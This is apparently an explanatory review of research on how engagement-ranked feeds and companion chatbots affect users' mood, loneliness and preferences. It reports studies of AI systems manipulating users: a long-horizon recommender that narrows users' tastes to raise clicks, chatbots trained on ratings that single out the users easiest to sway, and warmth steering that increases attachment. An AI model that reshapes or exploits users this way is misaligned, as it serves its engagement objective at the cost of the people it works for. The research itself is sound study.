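| A stranger's angry political post | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| A celebrity quiz | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.315 | 0.45 |
| A friend's news about her job | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Ranking by clicks puts the angry post first and the friend's news last. With the same posts and predictions, raising $w$ above about 0.29 puts the friend's news first, and raising it above 0.375 completely reverses the original order.

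Users' later satisfaction is harder to predict than their clicks, because a platform can record every click but few users answer surveys. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) mentions that YouTube has long used survey answers in its ranking. But Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely have such answers, so platforms still rank mostly by engagement.

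Emotion can be an input to this process or an outcome of it. It is an input when the system uses an estimate of the user's mood to improve its predictions. LUCID's music recommender gets this estimate from listeners' ratings, and other systems could infer it from skipped songs, the time of day or the listener's voice. Emotion is an outcome when the ranking changes how the user feels, which can happen even if the system has no information about her mood.

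Whether a mood estimate helps the user depends on how much the recommender weights each outcome when ranking posts. Suppose a system learns that a user is twice as likely to click on angry posts when she feels low. If it ranks by clicks, it will show her more angry posts at those times. If it ranks by her satisfaction the next day, it could use the same estimate to withhold them.

### Facebook's contagion experiment

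In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether emotions spread between friends online. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. In one, whenever a user's feed loaded, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. The other did the same with negative words. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

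People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. They also used slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had similarly small effects in the opposite direction.

The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. They wrote 3.3% fewer words when the feed hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. The researchers described the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and these figures would give a company a commercial reason to keep emotional posts in the feed.

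The experiment measured words, so it is weak evidence about feelings. People may adjust their tone to fit the posts around them without sharing the mood. The researchers replied that mimicry alone can't explain why hiding negative posts led to more positive words. But someone adjusting their tone to fit a more cheerful group would probably also use more positive words.

The paper caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. The researchers had argued that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. Cornell University's review board had decided that the experiment fell outside its program because Facebook ran it for internal purposes.

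Verma, the journal's editor, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research consent, but was concerned that the study may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and allowing participants to opt out. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, said in a statement quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* that the goal was "never to upset anyone" and that the effect was barely detectable. He conceded that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety it caused. According to Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) in *Unexpected expectations*, the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook.

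Kramer's defense is only partly convincing. A tiny average effect makes serious harm to most users unlikely, but it doesn't replace consent, and nobody could be sure beforehand that the effect would be tiny. Facebook could fairly say that it tests changes to its ranking all the time and that this test stood out mainly because researchers published it, but I think that is a reason to ask for consent more often.

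Researchers have since found other ways to study feeds. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed Twitter users for a week without changing what they saw, so they had to use a statistical model to separate contagion from other causes. In more recent experiments, volunteers install a browser extension that can collect or reorder the posts in their feeds without the platform's help.

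### What engagement ranking does to anger

Milli and colleagues used such an extension in February 2023 to collect two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set contained the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

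The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose made readers feel more of every emotion measured. Anger rose most, by 0.27 standard deviations, and by 0.37 among political tweets. Anxiety and happiness each rose by 0.12, and sadness by 0.09. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that a platform keeps users by making them feel good.

Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, they slightly preferred Twitter's selections to the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the most recent political tweets to the political tweets Twitter selected, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so people can spend more time on a feed even when they like its political tweets less.

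Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by these stated preferences. The top ten made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's ranking did. However, this feed had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and the share of tweets attacking those opponents hardly changed, so people may feel better partly because they see less disagreement. The analysis was exploratory, and participants rated tweets one at a time, which is different from scrolling past them.

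### Changing real feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). A language model scored political posts for signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For seven of the ten days, a browser extension moved high-scoring posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

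Participants rated their feelings on a scale from 0 to 100 in short surveys in the feed. Seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by 5.05 points and sadness by 3.68, while seeing more raised anger by 5.13 points and sadness by 4.38. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. When the researchers asked participants afterward about their emotions on social media over the past week, they found no significant differences.

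Survey placement probably explains part of this contrast. In the experiment that reduced hostility, the control group's survey came right after a hostile post, while the treated group's appeared where such a post would have been. The comparison therefore measures how a hostile post makes people feel for the next few seconds or minutes. A feed could provoke many of these brief reactions without changing how someone remembers the week.

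The study later appeared in the journal Science. Stanford (2025) suggests that such tools may one day let users control their own social media algorithms. This would suit people who think everyone should choose their own moods, since a user could ask for less hostility without X's agreement.

The most recent large trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), lasted much longer. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 people in the final sample had agreed to small changes in what they saw. Two of the rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. The other three added news from reliable outlets, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or posts that both parties' supporters were likely to value.

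The researchers measured well-being with five questions about the past two weeks, such as how often people had felt cheerful or calm. Across all five rankings, the average effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03. This makes a large average effect, good or bad, very unlikely. Answers to a question in the feed about feeling angry, sad or disgusted also showed no effect, but there were only 2,297 of them, too few to detect a change as small as the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

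The rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content that affected them badly. The effect on their experiences was −0.038 overall and strongest for the rankings that added news (−0.068) or challenged stereotypes (−0.064).

The trial changed feeds only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites. Reordering feeds for so little time each day was unlikely to change anyone's mood much. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the same changes might have had larger effects there.

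### Why a recommender might change what people like

All these experiments compare feeds that somebody designed in advance. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over many sessions can also increase engagement by changing the user's tastes. Suppose a user clicks on five of the ten items in each session because her tastes are broad. Two sessions of narrower recommendations get only three clicks each, but leave her with a strong taste that yields eight clicks in every later session. Over four sessions, narrowing her tastes gets 22 clicks instead of 20, so a system that plans at least that far ahead will do it, while one that plans only one session ahead will not.

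Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking for this before a company releases a new recommender. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the model assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices, then infers the preferences that best explain the records.
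2. Use the model to simulate users of the new recommender. It predicts a choice, updates the preferences, takes the next set of recommendations and repeats.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with a baseline that the designers consider safe.

They use two baselines, the user's initial preferences and those she would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. They call the second kind "natural" shifts. To penalize other shifts, they train the recommender to maximize

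$$V(\text{current}) + a\,V(\text{initial}) + b\,V(\text{natural})$$

Here $V$ is the value of the item she chooses at each step, judged by the preferences in brackets. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much the two baselines count. An ordinary engagement system uses only the first term, so its objective contains no penalty for replacing her tastes.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The scores below are totals over each simulated user's history, and higher is better.

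| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-range planner got the most engagement, but it did this by giving users tastes their earlier selves would not have shared. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

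Those results came from training the recommender directly on the simulated users. The penalty still worked when the recommender trained on the model's estimates of those users. The estimates made the unpenalized planner look much safer than it was, with a combined score of 7.17 rather than the true 3.36, but it still ranked below the penalized planner.

The experiment shows that the incentive can exist and that designers can reduce it. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to produce the incentive, by having some tastes make users more predictable than others. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much of this undesirable influence real recommenders have, but companies such as YouTube and Meta had already begun using reinforcement learning for recommendations. Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern about AI assistants, which might gain by making their users' preferences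 more predictable.

The baselines are also debatable. Random picks from a platform full of angry posts are hardly a natural influence. Penalizing departures from a user's initial preferences raises the familiar problem of always deferring to the earlier self. If a depressed user starts out wanting only bleak songs, the penalty discourages recommendations that could help her enjoy anything else.

### Small averages and vulnerable people

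An average effect of −0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that 2% of people feel worse by a full standard deviation while nobody else changes. The second possibility matters much more, but the average is the same in both cases. Even the precise result from Stray and colleagues is compatible with serious harm to up to 4% of users, or more if others benefited.

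Recommenders may affect some users more than others. J-PAL's *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Mental Health and Well-being Effects*, a description of a research project, argues that young Americans with low incomes are at particular risk because they use social media more and are more vulnerable to unflattering comparisons and manipulative advertising. This is the project's starting assumption, not a finding. In simulations, chatbots trained on ratings learned to single out the few users who were easiest to sway. A recommender that personalizes every feed might do something similar.

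Stray and colleagues compared effects by party, race and gender, and found no significant differences in well-being. They did not report results for people who were already unhappy. They could still analyze that group, because participants answered the well-being questions before the trial. But if a tenth of participants started with low scores, the margin of error for that group would be about three times as wide as for the full sample, or roughly 0.12 standard deviations either way, so the analysis could detect only a fairly large effect.

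### Feeds built to improve mood

None of these field experiments rewarded a recommender for improving how people felt. They tested feeds designed to increase engagement, reduce hostility or better inform voters. LUCID's music system improved only *predicted* mood. We therefore don't know whether a feed trained on mood would make people happier, for how long, or with what downsides.

In existing research, ranking hostile posts lower made people less angry but no calmer, so it may be easier for a feed to stop provoking people than to make them feel good. How often the system measures mood would probably matter a lot, since Piccardi and colleagues found clear effects within the feed and none in the survey afterward. A feed trained to improve mood over the next few minutes could score well by removing news, disagreement and other people's troubles, including a friend's post about her mother's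 death, which most people would want to see.

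## Whether companion chatbots leave people better off

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can make a lonely person feel less lonely. Benefits are much harder to find a month later, and people who use chatbots heavily often report being worse off than people who don't. Researchers' conclusions depend a good deal on whom they compare the chatbot users with.

### Relief within minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had online workers spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or sitting alone doing nothing. Others talked to a chatbot that the researchers presented as a person. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after, with higher scores meaning lonelier. The last column gives the fall in loneliness, measured in standard deviations.

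| Activity | People analyzed | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The chatbot's advantage was almost 12 points over doing nothing and under 4 over YouTube, and it had no advantage over another person. The comparison with doing nothing makes the chatbot look better because sitting alone without a phone made people lonelier. The groups were small enough that chatbots could be about 6 points better or worse than people, and those people were strangers from the same website, not friends.

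*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) uses a fairer comparison, between people who talked to a chatbot and people who spent the same time writing about the same topics in a journal. The people who talked to the chatbot were still happier in the moment.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. In the final sample, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. People's loneliness before chatting fell by about 1.4 points a day, or 8 over the week, compared with the roughly 35 points expected if the relief from each conversation had lasted until the next day's session. Loneliness fell by about as much among the people without a chatbot. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the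 daily check-ins caring. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the decline over the week.

A hedonist can still count the 6 points as a benefit while they last, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is ten minutes or most of the evening.

### Six weeks against a waiting list

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the wellness app Flourish by randomly assigning 486 students at three American colleges to either the app or a waiting list. Students with the app used it about three and a half days a week. After six weeks, their positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher than that of students on the waiting list. Their loneliness had also fallen slightly more, and they scored a little higher on belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. The app made no significant difference to negative mood,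 depression, anxiety or stress.

Comparisons with a waiting list tend to make any treatment look more effective than it is. Students who receive an app know the researchers hope it will help, and may answer the questionnaires accordingly. Students on the list know they are getting nothing yet, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the app later. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effects may come from such general causes. Six of the twelve main measures improved significantly, which is more than chance would usually produce, but a wish to please the researchers could improve scores on several of them at once.

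Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish. De Freitas, a co-author, advises the company, holds shares in it, and led the study of goodbyes in which Flourish did well.

Flourish also differs from most companions in encouraging users to spend time with other people, for example by suggesting that they compliment somebody. Cachia and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall in students' loneliness. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effects of companions that try to keep users talking.

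### A chatbot or a fellow student

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, students texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, texted a chatbot called Sam or wrote a brief journal entry. According to PsyPost, the researchers instructed Sam to listen actively, validate students' emotions and express care. Students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day.

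Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, a chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of "being known by another person". That may be the reason, but there are more ordinary ones. Another first-year can suggest lunch or introduce you to a roommate. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companions, notes that the students paired with a human had briefly met their partners in person beforehand. The review also says it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.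 If Sam didn't, it would poorly represent companion apps that do.

These students were also surrounded by thousands of other people who wanted to make friends. A housebound widower has no such peers around him, so the journal may be the more relevant comparison for him. Even that result is somewhat uncertain, because with about 100 students per group, a comparison of final scores would often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

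### Taking a chatbot's advice

People also ask chatbots for advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among those with very serious problems, 62% said they had.

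Their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation it was lower, perhaps because thinking about personal problems is less pleasant than thinking about hobbies. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none. The figure for following advice also calls for some caution, since 60% of the hobby group said they had followed advice too.

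If people follow advice this readily, bad advice matters even when it is rare. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to catch harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked at whether it matters how much a chatbot knows about its user. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a survey the user had filled in, and the rest had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mostly with repeated use and much less with personalization. Asking the chatbot for advice could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people. But every group used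 a chatbot, so answering the same questions every day could explain some of the change.

### Making a chatbot warmer

The most informative trial so far varied the chatbot's personality while keeping everything else the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a *steering vector*, a pattern $v$ that researchers add to a language model's internal activity $h$ to change its behavior:

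$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The researchers used a pattern that made the model seek a relationship with the user by joking, simulating emotions and claiming experiences of its own. With the pattern's strength, $\lambda$, set to 1, the model was very warm. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and others discussed politics.

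The table compares the warm settings with the cold ones. The first five differences are in points on a 100-point scale, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | about +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | about +4 |
| Pleasantness of mood just after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
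| Wish for AI companionship in the future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |

The effect on emotional health was precisely estimated to be near zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Mood rose slightly after each conversation, but this lift shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional health by the end. Mood just after a chat is therefore a poor proxy for emotional health a month later.

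The trial also shows a drawback of training on quick ratings. The warm models' advantage in engagement fell by nearly two-thirds over 20 conversations, while their users became more attached. A company that asked for ratings only on the first day would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warmth later and would miss the attachment. Attachment peaked at a setting of about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, which is closer to that peak than to neutral.

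About 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while enjoying the model less. The researchers describe this as *wanting* a companion more while *liking* it less, the same distinction researchers draw for rats pressing a lever. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. The difference was larger, one additional person for every 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model and those who discussed politics with a cold one.

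Wanting a model more without liking it more is an early warning sign, but it falls well short of addiction. The team sorted people by whether their ratings rose or fell over four weeks, and random changes in ratings will put some people in every category. Another 14% showed the opposite pattern, liking the model more without wanting it more. But random changes don't explain why the warm models produced more cases of wanting without liking than the cold ones.

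The topic of conversation also had a small effect. After four weeks, people who had discussed emotional topics had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who had discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to a model only once. The political group had better emotional health than these people, and the emotional group had about the same, so emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

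### How self-selection can make heavy use look harmful

In the largest trial of ordinary ChatGPT use, Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They collected more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. None of these assignments made a significant difference to loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Time spent with the chatbot was not randomly assigned, but people who chose to use it for longer were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

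People chose how long to use the chatbot, so this finding may reflect who uses chatbots heavily more than what chatbots do to them. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Out of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely, with a loneliness score of 60 out of 100, and the other 800 score 30. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, but only a tenth of the others do.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
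|---|---|---|
| Lonely people (score 60) | 100 | 100 |
| Other people (score 30) | 80 | 720 |
| Average loneliness | 46.7 | 33.7 |

Heavy users are 13 points lonelier than light users on average, even though the chatbot had no effect on them. If it had instead helped, making every heavy user 5 points less lonely, they would average 41.7 and still be 8 points lonelier than light users.

Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring loneliness at the start and comparing people who began with the same score. In the example, that removes the whole difference. In a real study, events after the start can also affect both loneliness and chatbot use. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and also spend his evenings with the chatbot, and adjusting for his starting score would not account for this. The most direct test would be to pay a random half of a chatbot's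 heavy users to stop for a month.

### People who already use companions

Unlike trials, observational studies cover people who chose a companion chatbot for their own reasons and may have used it for years, but they can't easily separate the chatbot's effects from those reasons.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also shared their transcripts. At first, more intense use seemed to go with higher well-being, and people who were proud of their use or found it meaningful scored well. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower well-being, especially if they used it mainly for companionship. Willingness to share sensitive information also went with lower well-being.

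Self-selection could produce all of these results. People who enjoy a product tend to use it a lot, unhappy people with few friends have the strongest reason to seek comfort from a machine, and people in trouble have more sensitive things to share. The headline's "may worsen" could be right, but the survey data are not enough to distinguish that possibility from self-selection.

Asking people why they use chatbots misses much of their use for companionship and support. Just under 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but about half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner, and more than 80% of the shared transcripts involved seeking emotional or social support.

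Surveying the same people over time helps to show whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or after it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times in a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the researchers also asked about events such as breakups and relocations, which could have affected both isolation and chatbot use.

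This is better evidence of harm than a single survey, but it depends on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. Chatbot use predicted later isolation when they measured isolation with a single question, but it didn't predict feeling less connected later on a broader measure of social connection. On both measures, less connected people turned to chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory. The same sequence could also appear if people were slowly drifting away from friends for another reason.

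Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to follow people for longer. They compared 1,984 Replika users with people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and with other Reddit users, matching the groups on their earlier writing and behavior. They used software to look for signs of distress in each person's posts for a year before and a year after their first post in a Replika forum. In the second year, the Replika users expressed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts than either comparison group.

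Loneliness hardly changed among the Replika users but fell in the two comparison groups, so the change is less dramatic than it sounds. The rise in suicidal language among the Replika users is more worrying. However, matching can't account for events that happen at about the time someone joins, and people sometimes turn to a companion chatbot because of a bereavement. One of the 15 users the researchers interviewed had lost a partner and gave a chatbot the role of girlfriend.

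The researchers found their users through posts written from January 2023 onward, a period that includes Replika's removal of erotic role play that February. Some of the distress may therefore come from losing a companion rather than having one, a difference that would matter to a regulator.

The interviews also include benefits that the software couldn't count. When one man's conversations with a friend kept ending early, he used a fictional character to practice what he wanted to say. Another user got advice to look for more people to talk to at a time when, he said, "there was no one with me".

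### Where the findings conflict

The trials disagree less than their headlines do, because they compared chatbots with different things over different periods.

| People and period | Chatbot compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants, one week | Answering questions only | Less lonely after each chat, but no faster improvement from day to day |
| Students, six weeks | A waiting list | Slightly better mood, slightly less lonely; depression and anxiety unchanged |
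| Students, two weeks | A one-sentence journal | No difference in loneliness |
| Students, two weeks | Texting a fellow student | Less relief from loneliness |
| British adults, one chat, two to three weeks later | A chat about hobbies | No difference in well-being |
| British adults, four weeks | A colder chatbot | More attachment; no difference in emotional or social health |

A chatbot did as well as a stranger in De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment but worse in Li and colleagues' trial. Both results can be right, because a stranger you talk to once is pleasant company, but one you text every day for two weeks may become a friend. A company could therefore run an honest short test, find that its chatbot does as well as a person, and be wrong about its effects over a semester.

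Flourish reduced loneliness and Sam didn't, but these results may not conflict either. The reduction with Flourish was small, and Li and colleagues' trial would probably have missed a benefit of that size. Flourish also had an easier comparison, and its design pushed students toward other people.

The trials and the observational studies are harder to reconcile. The trials found little lasting harm to average well-being, while the surveys and Reddit posts link heavy use to loneliness and distress. Self-selection may explain the whole difference, since people who are already lonely or distressed may use chatbots more. But the trials also tested only light use, such as ten minutes on a weekday. Nobody has randomly assigned people to spend four hours a night with a companion that has a name and a shared history with them.

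Most participants were also not the people critics worry about. Trials that recruit from the general population include few people who are severely isolated or ill. None of these trials studied schoolchildren, the group most of the new rules on companions are meant to protect. The trials may also miss some benefits, since people who badly want a companion could gain more from one than volunteers paid to talk to it.

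A trial of this size can't detect rare disasters. If a companion chatbot drove one user in 10,000 into a crisis, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely include no cases, but a service with 100 million users would cause 10,000. Kirk and colleagues mention the lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. Evidence about such harms has to come from companies' records, hospitals and courts.
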